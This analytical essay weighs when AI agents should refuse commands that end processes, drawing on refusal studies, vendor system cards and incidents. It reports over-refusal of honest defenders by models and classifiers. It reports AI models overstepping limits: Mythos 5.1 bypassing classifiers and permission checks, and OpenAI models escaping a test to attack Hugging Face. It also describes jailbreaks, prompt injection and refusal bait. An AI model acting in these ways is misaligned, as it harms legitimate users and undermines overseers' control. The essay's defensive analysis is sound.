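SC Media, a trade news outlet, reports that an unnamed outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past safeguards) on the launch version of Fable. The model didn't comply with any single-message request for help with evading defences. But single messages are the easy case for safeguards. GTG-1002 relied on many small messages, and another tester, Trajectory Labs, got a model with safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw after five days of repeated attempts.

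OpenAI trains its models to refuse and also restricts access. According to the website The Context (2026), OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber follows the same template as Anthropic's verification programme, offering stronger capabilities to users who prove their identity.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and in early testing it recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, much of the earlier blocking added no safety. A defender of caution can answer that nobody knew this in September, and that it is right to block broadly at first and narrow the blocks later when the harm from blocking too little is permanent.

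### One policy for every user

An AI developer's decision about how to handle a request applies to everyone who sends similar words, because the same model and classifiers answer them all. If a thousand administrators and one extortionist send identical text, they get the same treatment. An administrator who gets an odd request from a colleague decides only that case, and can phone the colleague to ask about it.

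Refusing all requests of a given kind can be justified even when nearly all of them are honest. Let p be the share of requests that are hostile, H the loss from carrying out a hostile one, and C the loss from refusing an honest one. Refusing them all causes less expected loss than granting them all when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). If H is a thousand times C, that threshold is about one hostile request in a thousand. H should include only harm that happens because the agent complied. There is a separate dispute about how much of that harm there is when attackers could type the command themselves.

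Nobody seems to know how likely a request to end a process is to be malicious. That probability can't be calculated from the 832 banned accounts, because Guru and colleagues had no count of honest users who made the same requests. The case for caution therefore rests mostly on the harm from a malicious request being very large.

Wrongly helping to kill a process can do more lasting harm than wrongly refusing. Restarting an EDR agent takes a moment, but files that an attacker encrypted while it was down stay encrypted, and if the attacker also deleted the backups, the company may never recover its data. Attackers now need little time. In one intrusion from Anthropic's September report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An administrator whose request is refused can often type the command themselves, and a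 developer whose agent refuses too often can correct that in the next release.

The uniformity of AI agents also helps the attacker. Thirty help-desk employees would react to the same lie in different ways, and one might report it, but copies of one agent are likely to react much alike. A wording that works once is therefore worth trying everywhere. GTG-50020 found one path that worked and repeated it against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each.

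### Applying it to the four requests

Anthropic's categories don't settle how to treat requests A to D. Its prohibited list includes "living off the land", the use of tools already present on a victim's machine, and attackers use `taskkill` and `net stop` this way. But everyone else uses the same commands for general IT administration, which is on the benign list. The case for caution therefore depends on the likely losses.

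The case for caution is weak when an agent is asked to end an unknown program that is using all the CPU. If the request is hostile, the attacker is probably removing a rival's cryptominer or interrupting somebody's report. That does about as much harm as leaving an honest administrator with an overloaded server, so refusing is the better choice only if more than half of such requests are hostile. The case is stronger when an attacker has planted text for the agent to read, because the text can change which process the agent thinks it should end. Safeguards against this should protect the choice of target, and refusing to end processes in general is a clumsy way to do that.

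Case B, where the suspicious process is the EDR agent, fits the argument much better, because the loss goes unnoticed and helps the attacker with the next steps. But if the EDR service is protected, `taskkill` fails. The danger comes afterwards, when a determined agent might look for another way to stop the service. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These incidents, together with a few in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and they served the user's task, not a goal of the model's own. In case B, an agent that stops when it is denied access prevents more harm than one that refuses to try the first command.

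Databases and backup services have no such protection, so in C the agent's command will normally work. Stopping them on one server is easy to reverse, and the harm depends on what the attacker does next with their own tools. The argument supports checking who is asking and what else is going on, but it hardly justifies refusing every administrator who needs to do maintenance.

D uses the same commands on every server, so H grows with the number of servers on the list, and C may grow too. If the data centre is about to lose power, refusing could leave hundreds of databases to crash in the middle of a write. But the burden of a short pause to confirm the order is nearly the same for five hundred servers as for one, so the argument from scale supports pausing in D much more clearly than refusing.

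## The case that caution mostly blocks real repairs

Critics of refusals argue that attackers are rare and can use models that don't refuse, while defenders depend on the models their employers have approved, so a refusal usually stops somebody with a real problem to fix. Their main evidence comes from a student competition and one well-documented break-in. Developers' tests of newer models only partly support the critics' argument. None of this evidence measures refusals to end a process, so applying it to `taskkill` means extrapolating from other kinds of security work.

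### A competition full of defenders

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students run a live network while professional testers attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 single-message conversations from the competition with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, all at Scale AI, treat every request as legitimate, so they count every refusal as a mistake.

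The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates by task were 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

Wording made a difference too:

| What the message contained | Refused with it | Refused without it |
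|---|---|---|
| An attack term | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A claim of authorisation, among messages with an attack term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The attack terms came from a list of eleven that included "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "C2" (command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs malware). Claims of authorisation were phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side. When the researchers had the messages rewritten to remove these claims, refusals of the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

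Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of authorisation might backfire. The model may take the claim as a sign that the subject is sensitive, or it may have learned that people who volunteer such claims are often lying. The second lesson would be reasonable, since the GTG-1002 spies got Claude's help by claiming to work for security firms. But it leaves honest defenders unable to convince the model of who they are, so they need some way to prove their authority outside the conversation.

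In his own summary of the work, Campbell adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This effect disappeared when the message also contained an attack term or a claim of authorisation.

If these patterns hold for ending processes, they put the best-informed defenders at a disadvantage. An administrator who has only noticed a slow server asks the agent to end whatever is using the CPU, while one who has diagnosed the fault asks it to kill the reverse shell (a program that gives an intruder a command line on the machine) or the C2 process. "Reverse shell" and "C2 process" both contain a term from the list.

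### Are the models reacting to words or to meaning?

The researchers also tried to find out what triggers a refusal. They used a language model to turn each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained statistical models to predict refusals, some from the embeddings and some from other features, and scored each one by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused message above a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

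Embeddings alone scored 0.827. Attack terms and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, barely better than guessing, and the type of task scored 0.569. Refused messages also clustered. The models had refused, on average, 32.7% of the ten messages closest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request's meaning is to harmful content, not to particular words. In a summary, Campbell instead blames "surface-level lexical cues". The paper's explanation is more convincing, because the published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 messages contained any of the eleven terms. About 255 of the 291 refusals were to messages with none of the terms, so the list could not have predicted most refusals.

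The data don't fully support the stronger conclusion, about closeness to harmful content. An embedding captures nearly everything about a message, including its topic and phrasing, so it can predict refusals without showing which of those things matters. The dataset also contains no attackers' requests, so the researchers could not measure how close a message was to a harmful one. They acknowledge that what the boundary represents is an open question. If they are right about meaning, though, an administrator gains little by writing "stop" instead of "kill".

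### How far the study can be trusted

The models date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. That alone rules out using 12.2% as a current figure.

The refusal labels are a less obvious problem. A program marked a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes clear refusals such as "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". The answer "process 4312 is potentially malicious, and here is how to end it" would therefore count as a refusal. Helpful answers about malware are especially likely to contain such phrases, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

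Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They marked 35% as refusals, while the program had marked 50%, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. The program must therefore have wrongly marked 35 responses as refusals and missed 5 real ones. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow for the overall rate. The program marked half the sample as refusals but only an eighth of the full dataset, so the sample must have heavily overrepresented responses with that label. If the sample's error rates apply to the full dataset, about 100 of the 291 responses marked as refusals weren't refusals, and the program missed about 105 others. These errors would nearly cancel out, so the overall rate of 12.2% may be about right even though about a third of the refusal labels are wrong. However, the estimate of missed refusals rests on only five responses.

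Wrong labels distort results more in small groups, and some of the most striking results come from very small groups. Judging by the percentages, about ten messages combined an attack term with a claim of authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate represents about five refusals. Roughly 130 messages claimed authorisation in total. The fall to 13.7% after rewriting means about ten fewer refusals.

Most of the comparisons are also observational. Students who wrote "payload" were probably asking for different things from students who didn't, and those requests may have contributed more to the refusals than the word did. The rewriting test is better because it keeps the task the same, but the one example in the paper changes more than the claim. A student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes", and the rewrite changed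 the purpose to "to enhance our skills". Models can also answer the same message differently a second time, and the paper reports no rerun of the original wording for comparison. The example also casts doubt on whether every request was defensive, since a tool for guessing passwords across a network is an attacker's tool, whatever the student wanted it for.

Two larger gaps separate the study from agents killing processes: the students were chatting, and the models could only reply with text. An agent can look up what a process is before deciding, which might make it refuse less. Campbell and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that an agent whose request fails can't rephrase it as a person would, and might leave a system exposed while reporting the job done. They also point out that companies tend to tell their agents they are authorised to handle threats, and statements of that kind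 went with more refusals in the study. These concerns are reasonable, but the study didn't test any agents.

The study also had no category for ending a process. The researchers sorted messages into eight types of task by matching words, and "end process 4312" matches none of them. "Kill this malware" would count as malware analysis, along with requests to dissect and study malicious programs. The category rates therefore don't give even a rough figure for process termination. The study does show that models in use in 2024 refused a noticeable share of honest defenders, and that saying "I'm authorised" did not reliably prevent refusals.

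### The Hugging Face lockout

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload, ran into the same problem with much newer models during a real security incident. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

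The company's responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, so they first sent the log to leading models through commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

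Log analysis was the only task that the models in the Scale AI study never refused. Campbell attributes this to how little attack language the task involves. But Hugging Face's logs contained a lot of attack language, and safety classifiers scan the files as well as the question.

This is the best documented case of safeguards getting in a defender's way during an attack. It is less clear evidence about repairs, because the blocked work was analysis. Hugging Face also removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It doesn't report any model refusing to help with those repairs, or say whether anyone asked one to. It also doesn't name the providers or say how many requests they blocked.

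Later retellings are more dramatic than Hugging Face's own account. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face reports no delay, although trying the other models first must have taken some time. It also says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other companies to have a model of their own tested and ready before an incident.

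The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that during an attack, defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said that the guardrails had impaired defensive security. A month earlier, the administration had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. Within about five weeks, American developers had therefore faced both official pressure over safeguards that were too weak and public criticism that they were too strict.

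### Rules that bind only one side

Hugging Face's experience strengthened an older complaint that safeguards on hosted models restrict the people who follow the rules. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told the broadcaster CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". He expects that disadvantage to grow as open models improve.

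Cisco Talos sets out the argument most fully. Few security teams can afford to run a leading model themselves, so they rent one with its safeguards in place. When it refuses a task, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which Talos calls the "safety penalty". Attackers can avoid this by downloading a model that refuses much less, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or by stripping the safety training out of another one. Talos accepts that defenders used to get something in return for putting up with refusals, because hosted models were far ahead of open ones. It argues that they now gain little because open models have closed most of that gap.

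Talos wants to keep AI safeguards but have the organisation that uses the model control them. It suggests several arrangements, from buying the hardware to sharing a model across an industry. The one closest to what many companies already have is a gateway that detects when a hosted model refuses a request and sends it to a smaller, unrestricted model. Talos also advises companies to measure their own refusal rates but gives no rate itself, so the size of the penalty remains unknown.

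The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example for this argument. Five days after the company disclosed it, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off their refusals for the test. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post by a technology services company that largely agrees with Talos, concedes that this "cuts two ways". It is true that a usage policy restricted the defender and not the attacker. But nobody had chosen an open model to get around a refusal. The attack came from some of the strongest models in existence, running without the safeguards that are meant to prevent the public versions from doing the same.

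The argument also depends on what the defender needs the model for. Nobody at Hugging Face could have read 17,000 events in an afternoon, so losing access to a strong model mattered. Ending a process, by contrast, takes one command. If the hosted model refuses, a gateway like the one Talos describes can pass the job to almost any small model, and an administrator at the keyboard can type the command. A refused `taskkill` therefore usually reduces safety only slightly. The loss is greater when the agent is working unattended, or when the administrator needs the model to find out which of several hundred processes is malicious. Identifying the process is analysis, where the evidence of over-refusal is much stronger.

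Some people who accept the asymmetry still don't want the safeguards removed. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that developers should rethink who gets access to which capabilities. OpenAI did roughly this after the attack by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

### Malware that tries to be refused

If certain text reliably makes a model refuse, an attacker can plant that text. WWT claims that attackers already do this, and its post describes malware containing passages about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, included only to trigger an AI scanner's safety filter and make the scanner decline to read the file. WWT says that analysts increasingly treat the trick as standard.

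WWT's post names no malware family or researcher for that claim, and the reports it does name mostly concern something else. Check Point Research found a malware sample in 2025 containing text that instructed any AI reading it to call the file harmless. This was ordinary prompt injection, meant to produce a wrong answer rather than a refusal. Cloudflare's researchers saw detection accuracy fall as low as 12%, but their test combined messages addressed to the AI with malicious code buried in large amounts of other code, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. The closest support is a catalogue from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which WWT says lists tripping a model's safety filters as a technique seen in real attacks. Attackers have probably tried the trick, but WWT gives little reason to think it is common.

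An attacker could easily try this against an agent that ends processes. Whoever starts a program chooses its name and launch command, and both appear in the list an agent reads when it looks for the process causing trouble. A line of forbidden text in a cryptominer's name or launch command might stop the agent from investigating further. WWT's post describes malware that defeats scanners, but none of its examples involves an agent trying to end a process.

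In one of Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran Fable 5.1 through 37 scenarios in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent would read. The classifiers handed roughly half of the runs in coding scenarios to the older Opus 4.8, and fewer than 10% in the other scenarios, according to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted text or the task itself triggered them. But the runs continued with the older model, which resisted the hidden instructions about as well as Fable did. So if an administrator asked Fable to kill a miner with bait in its name, the job would probably pass to a weaker model that could still do it. The bait is more dangerous to an unattended agent whose developer hasn't turned the fallback on, because a block then ends the job.

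### What newer models refuse

Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes a test much closer to an agent's work than anything in the Scale AI study. The company gave its models the standard Claude Code tools and 61 sensitive but allowed requests, such as running network reconnaissance tools or analysing the results of a penetration test. It also gave them 61 requests that they should refuse, including writing malware. Each model received each request ten times.

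| Model | Allowed requests it helped with | Malicious requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

These rates are far better than those of the 2024 models, although the two sets of requests differ too much for a direct comparison. Mythos 5.1 failed about 10 of its 610 attempts, and refusing a single request every time would account for all of them. But progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5, the most helpful model in the table, also helped with malicious requests most often.

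Other tests in the September card also indicate that the models themselves now rarely over-refuse. In one, another model played the user in about 4,100 simulated sessions on all kinds of subjects, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 about as uncooperative as its other recent models. In another, which used harmless single questions, Mythos 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on the claude.ai website. Presumably few of those questions were about server administration.

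All of these tests ran without the safety classifiers that a Fable user would face, which do much of the blocking. To measure the classifiers, Anthropic sampled real security-related work from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The classifiers are meant to allow this kind of work, which includes incident response and containment, when a responder would end a malicious process. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than those on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

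That last difference is the best current evidence for the critics. The underlying model will help with nearly everything it should, but a separate system stops some of the same users, more of them on Fable than on Opus 5. Anthropic has been narrowing what it blocks. It has let all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities since July, and it extended this to Fable 5.1 in September.

Anthropic tests whether an automated attacker can get its models to carry out parts of a ransomware attack, including terminating backups. It reports no matching figure for an administrator who needs to stop a backup before maintenance, and none of the examples it gives of allowed requests involves ending a process.

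### Who gets refused

A model that rarely refuses can still refuse mostly honest people if attackers are rare enough. Suppose that one request in a thousand is hostile and that a model behaves as Mythos 5.1 did in the Claude Code test. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse about 90 of the 100 hostile ones and fail on about 1,600 of the 99,900 honest ones. If all those failures are refusals, about 95% of the people it refuses are honest, and honest people remain the majority of those refused until about 1.7% of all requests are hostile. Anthropic picked its test requests because they were sensitive, and models refuse less in everyday work, so the share of refused people who are honest would be lower there.

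The critics are therefore probably right that refusals mostly hit honest users, at least where attackers are rare. But advocates of caution can agree, because they accept many small losses to honest users to prevent a few very large losses. To answer them, critics have to show either that defenders lose more than developers assume, as the Hugging Face case shows for analysis, or that many of the refusals prevent no harm.

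Help Net Security reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.2, which is some evidence of that last kind if the new safeguards are as robust as Anthropic says. But both claims come from Anthropic, and a percentage drop doesn't show how many blocks remain or how many of them stop someone from repairing a server.

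## The case for deciding by target, effect and verified authority

Some people think an agent should decide whether to refuse a command by considering which process it would end, what would follow, and whether someone entitled to decide has approved it. They don't think the word "kill" should count against a request, or that an unsupported "I'm on the security team" should count in its favour. Their proposal would change the grounds for refusing, whereas advocates of caution and their critics argue mainly about how often an agent should refuse.

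Developers already accept part of this argument. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate penetration testing from the harmful kind, and asks "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A model can't answer either question from the wording of a request, but it can judge what the request would do, so the best-developed proposal starts with effects.

### Judging a request by its content

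In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords or keys, download them, and then clear the last 24 hours of audit logs. The versions differed only in their opening words. All three models refused the version that began by stating a malicious purpose and complied with the other.

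The second result is the worrying one, because an attacker only has to avoid stating a malicious purpose. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, conclude that a refusal policy should rest on the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. That goes a little too far. Anyone can claim a good purpose, but few honest people announce a malicious one, so such an admission is good evidence.

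They rate each request on five properties:

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it fully complied | Almost none; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is hostile, given its severity, spread, reversibility and chance of detection | Negligible; catastrophic |
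| Technical complexity | The security expertise that a correct response would show | Non-expert; expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the completed task would improve the user's defences | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make this request or a very similar one | Almost never; routinely |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. A model that does most of the work makes a large difference only if the attacker couldn't have done that work himself. Offensive risk measures the harm he would do if he succeeded. If a request fits several kinds of attack, a developer can average the estimates or use the worst case.

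Benefit and frequency together indicate how much defenders would lose if an AI agent refused. Complexity also matters, because help with a difficult task lets less experienced defenders do it. The researchers judge harm request by request, since a few capable attackers cause most of the damage, but add up the benefit across all users.

Offensive risk is close to H in the earlier threshold calculation, where H is the loss from carrying out a hostile request. But estimating p, the share of requests that are hostile, requires knowing how often attackers make the same request as well as how often honest users do. Linder and colleagues list the attackers' frequency as a possible addition.

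The paper includes three sample policies, written as decision trees, but no formula for combining the ratings. The strictest policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five properties.

In one example close to disabling security software, a user asks the model to change a network monitor's rules so that transfers to certain addresses outside working hours raise no alert. Experts rated this as a minimal contribution to an attack, with medium risk and moderate defensive benefit, and as quite uncommon among honest users. Only the most permissive of the three policies allows it. The strictest policy also blocks a request to review a company's domain name settings and suggest safer ones, even though the experts thought this would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The researchers say that such a policy would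 certainly block too much.

### How well tested the framework is

Linder and colleagues developed the properties by trial and error. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them, ignoring stated intent. They then looked for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the definitions until they found no more obvious ones. The properties can therefore separate the examples these experts thought of.

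Nobody has measured how many attackers a policy built this way would stop, or how many defenders it would block. The paper doesn't give the number of requests or say how often the experts agreed. It mentions that they disagreed about whether extracting data from NTDS.dit, the Windows file that holds a network's account passwords in scrambled form, takes one to three years' experience or longer than that. It also calls the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommends basing them on real traffic instead. None of the ratings can be assigned automatically yet, and an agent that ends processes couldn't wait for a panel of experts. The scales aren't settled either, since the paper uses four or five levels for each property and Irregular's summary of the work, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, describes three.

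Some of the published ratings are hard to accept. In one request, the user wants every customer record copied to an outside server for analysis and tells the model not to use the company's normal approval process. The experts rated the request's defensive benefit as high and rated it as quite common among honest users. The paper pairs it with a request for a tool to test the company's own defences, which has the same ratings except that it takes more expertise. A hypothetical policy in the paper allows the copying and refuses the test. The pair is meant only to show that one property can change a decision, but none of the five properties records that the user is openly bypassing the people who should approve the transfer.

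The paper's argument against relying on MITRE's catalogue is more convincing. ATT&CK puts a script that starts automatically on a Windows computer under the same technique as one that does so on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows script as less risky, easier to write and much more common among honest users, but a developer who blocked the whole technique would block both. ATT&CK would also class requests C and D together as Service Stop, although one affects a single server and the other all of them.

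### Rating requests A to D

Linder and colleagues didn't rate any request to end a process. The ratings below use their scales but aren't theirs, and they assume that each command works. The last row is a request for code, included as a contrast to the other four.

| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Defensive benefit | Honest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: end an unknown program using all the CPU | Minimal | Low | Non-expert | Moderate if it is malware, otherwise negligible | Extremely common |
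| B: end the EDR agent | Meaningful | Medium | Non-expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon |
| C: stop the database and backups on one server | Minimal | Low | Non-expert | Negligible | Quite common |
| D: stop them on every server | Meaningful | High | 1–3 years' experience | Negligible | Occasional |
| Write a tool that disables security products | Meaningful | High | 3–10 years' experience or more | Moderate, for testing defences | Quite uncommon |

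Nearly any sensible policy would allow A. A policy based only on the user's words would also allow B, because the two requests read alike until the agent looks up the process. It makes more sense for an agent to assess the command after looking up the target, just before running it.

A bigger problem is that the strictest sample policy refuses Request C, because stopping a database for maintenance does nothing for security and so has negligible defensive benefit. The experts gave the same rating to converting images between formats, so the policy would refuse that too. Presumably the researchers meant the policy only for requests that a developer has already identified as security work. Most of an operations agent's work is ordinary upkeep, so a policy for it would have to count any benefit to the system's owner.

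The ratings only partly capture how the request to write a tool differs from the others. In A to D, the command runs on a particular machine, whose owner can say whether he wants the process ended. A tool works on any machine, and once the model has written it, the user can run it many times or sell it without anyone being able to check the targets. The criminals in Anthropic's count of banned accounts also mostly used AI to develop tools.

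For ending processes, acting is often safer than writing code, contrary to the suggestion in the paper that some organisations may want to let a model explain or write code but not act. An agent that stops a named service on its owner's server does one limited thing, whereas ransomware gangs buy general programs for killing security products. A developer can refuse to write such a program without refusing A, C or most versions of D.

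### Claims of authority

Content ratings don't settle C and D, because an honest request and a hostile one have the same immediate effect. They differ in whether the person responsible for the servers ordered the action.

Models are bad at judging authority from what a user says. The 2024 models in the Scale AI study refused more often when students claimed to be authorised, whereas the more recent Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims too readily. Anthropic scored its models on "treating unverifiable claims of authority or permission as verified" and then doing something they would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the increase over Opus 5 worrying because the behaviour includes accepting claims of permission for harmful actions.

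The finding comes from the same simulated sessions that Anthropic used to check for uncooperative behaviour, and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often Mythos 5.1 would believe a false claim from a real user. But there's no sign that newer models are steadily getting better at resisting false claims, so developers can't rely on newer models to solve the problem.

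Text an attacker plants in a log is an easier case in principle, because a log entry has no authority, whatever its wording. In practice, safeguard classifiers that react to subject matter can make an agent worse at recognising this. In one test Anthropic reports, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and got its planted instructions carried out in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Of the requests that got a valid response, the classifiers had redirected 95% to the older Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and obeyed none of the planted instructions.

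The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the requests Fable kept may have contained weaker attacks. The attacker had also trained on the same scenarios, which a real attacker couldn't do, and the two models showed no such gap on a fixed set of attacks. An extra detector that inspects whatever the agent reads cut the attacks' overall success rate to about 2%. Still, a classifier that passes a job to an older model because the log mentions malware may be giving it to one that is easier to fool.

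### Verifying people before they ask

Developers can check users in advance instead of relying on their claims. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a more permissive arrangement for a few organisations. It later added more tiers and now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, started in April.

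OpenAI has published an example of how verifying a user changes a model's response to the same request. The user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used web framework. By default, GPT-5.5 either shows a warning that the chat may be a security risk or refuses and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, OpenAI shows the same model building the exploit for a demonstration.

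Both companies put incident response in their lowest tier:

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Adults, businesses and governments |
| Work it covers | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking vulnerabilities and patches |
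| Models with looser safeguards | Mythos from 5.1, Opus and Sonnet from 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Time to approval | Target of two days | Not stated |
| After approval | Automatic on smaller plans; on Enterprise and API accounts an administrator must turn it on | Off until an administrator enables it and someone selects it for the request |

The higher tiers are for authorised attacks. Anthropic offers Red Team Access only to organisations and aims to process applications within two weeks, but high demand currently makes it miss that target. Specialized Access covers tests of power grids and other critical systems. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and sets no target time. Even at that level, it prohibits mass destruction of data, denial of service, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

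OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, is less useful than it sounds because the company's newest models keep their standard safeguards under it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse less only for customers with Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. This restriction matters more for analysing an attack than for ending a process.

Neither company lists ending a process among the things that verification allows. Anthropic tells users that they don't need its programme for everyday development and alert triage, and it already counts IT administration as benign. An administrator who needs to end a stuck report should therefore never need verification. Verification might help when a classifier reacts to a conversation full of malware, although both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked. Neither publishes how many blocks approval removes.

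### Applying during an attack

A team that waits for an incident before applying will probably get its approval too late. Two days is quick for a review, but an intruder may need only hours. Anthropic's target has at least improved since October, when the company promised on its help page to answer within seven business days for every tier.

Approval sometimes takes less time than the target. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This is one person's experience from a few weeks after the programme opened.

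Applying would also be difficult during an attack. An owner or administrator of the company's account has to submit the application, with identity documents and a business registration number. The company must already use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys at least every seven days. If the company uses Claude through a cloud provider, access to Mythos may take about five more business days after approval. If the intruder holds the administrator's account, the responders may not be able to apply.

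Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that responds to clients' incidents needs separate approval, which takes about another week. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to extend Daybreak access to third parties. A company that plans to call in outside specialists should find out beforehand which models those specialists may use on its servers.

These programmes help teams that enrol early and keep their access working, though enrolling early doesn't guarantee lasting access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says that he lost his approval after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI confirmed, and that a new check then found him ineligible. Another user reports the same problem beginning on 19 August. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*,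 a support reply states that applicants can neither retry nor appeal. Forum complaints don't show how common these problems are, but a team would want to test its access before relying on it.

### Authority over a particular server

When an AI developer verifies a user, it confirms that he is a real person doing security work at a real company, but not that he may stop the payroll database this afternoon. OpenAI counts dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse even when approved customers do it, but it has no way of knowing what a company's managers have authorised. The company does know, so it is better placed to control the commands that its agent runs.

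It can do this in four ways, and they work best together.

- **Roles** limit what the agent's account may do. An agent that only looks after web servers can run under an account that has no right to stop a database, and the operating system then rejects the command however persuasive the user is.
- **Allowlists** name the actions that need no further permission, such as restarting a particular web service. Anything else goes to a person.
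- **Approvals** make the agent wait until someone confirms a specific action. The request should give the name of the service and the number of servers, since "run this command?" tells the approver very little.
- **Change tickets** record planned work in advance, including which systems it affects, when, and who agreed to it. An agent can compare a command with the ticket and stop if they don't match.

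Request D shows how these fit together. Before a planned power cut, a ticket would list the servers and the hour. The agent could stop the services on those servers at that time without asking again, but would pause if the list it received included forty machines that weren't on the ticket. An attacker with one administrator's password would have to file a ticket and get a second person to approve it. The agent could carry out Request A without approval on a test machine, but need approval on a server that handles payments.

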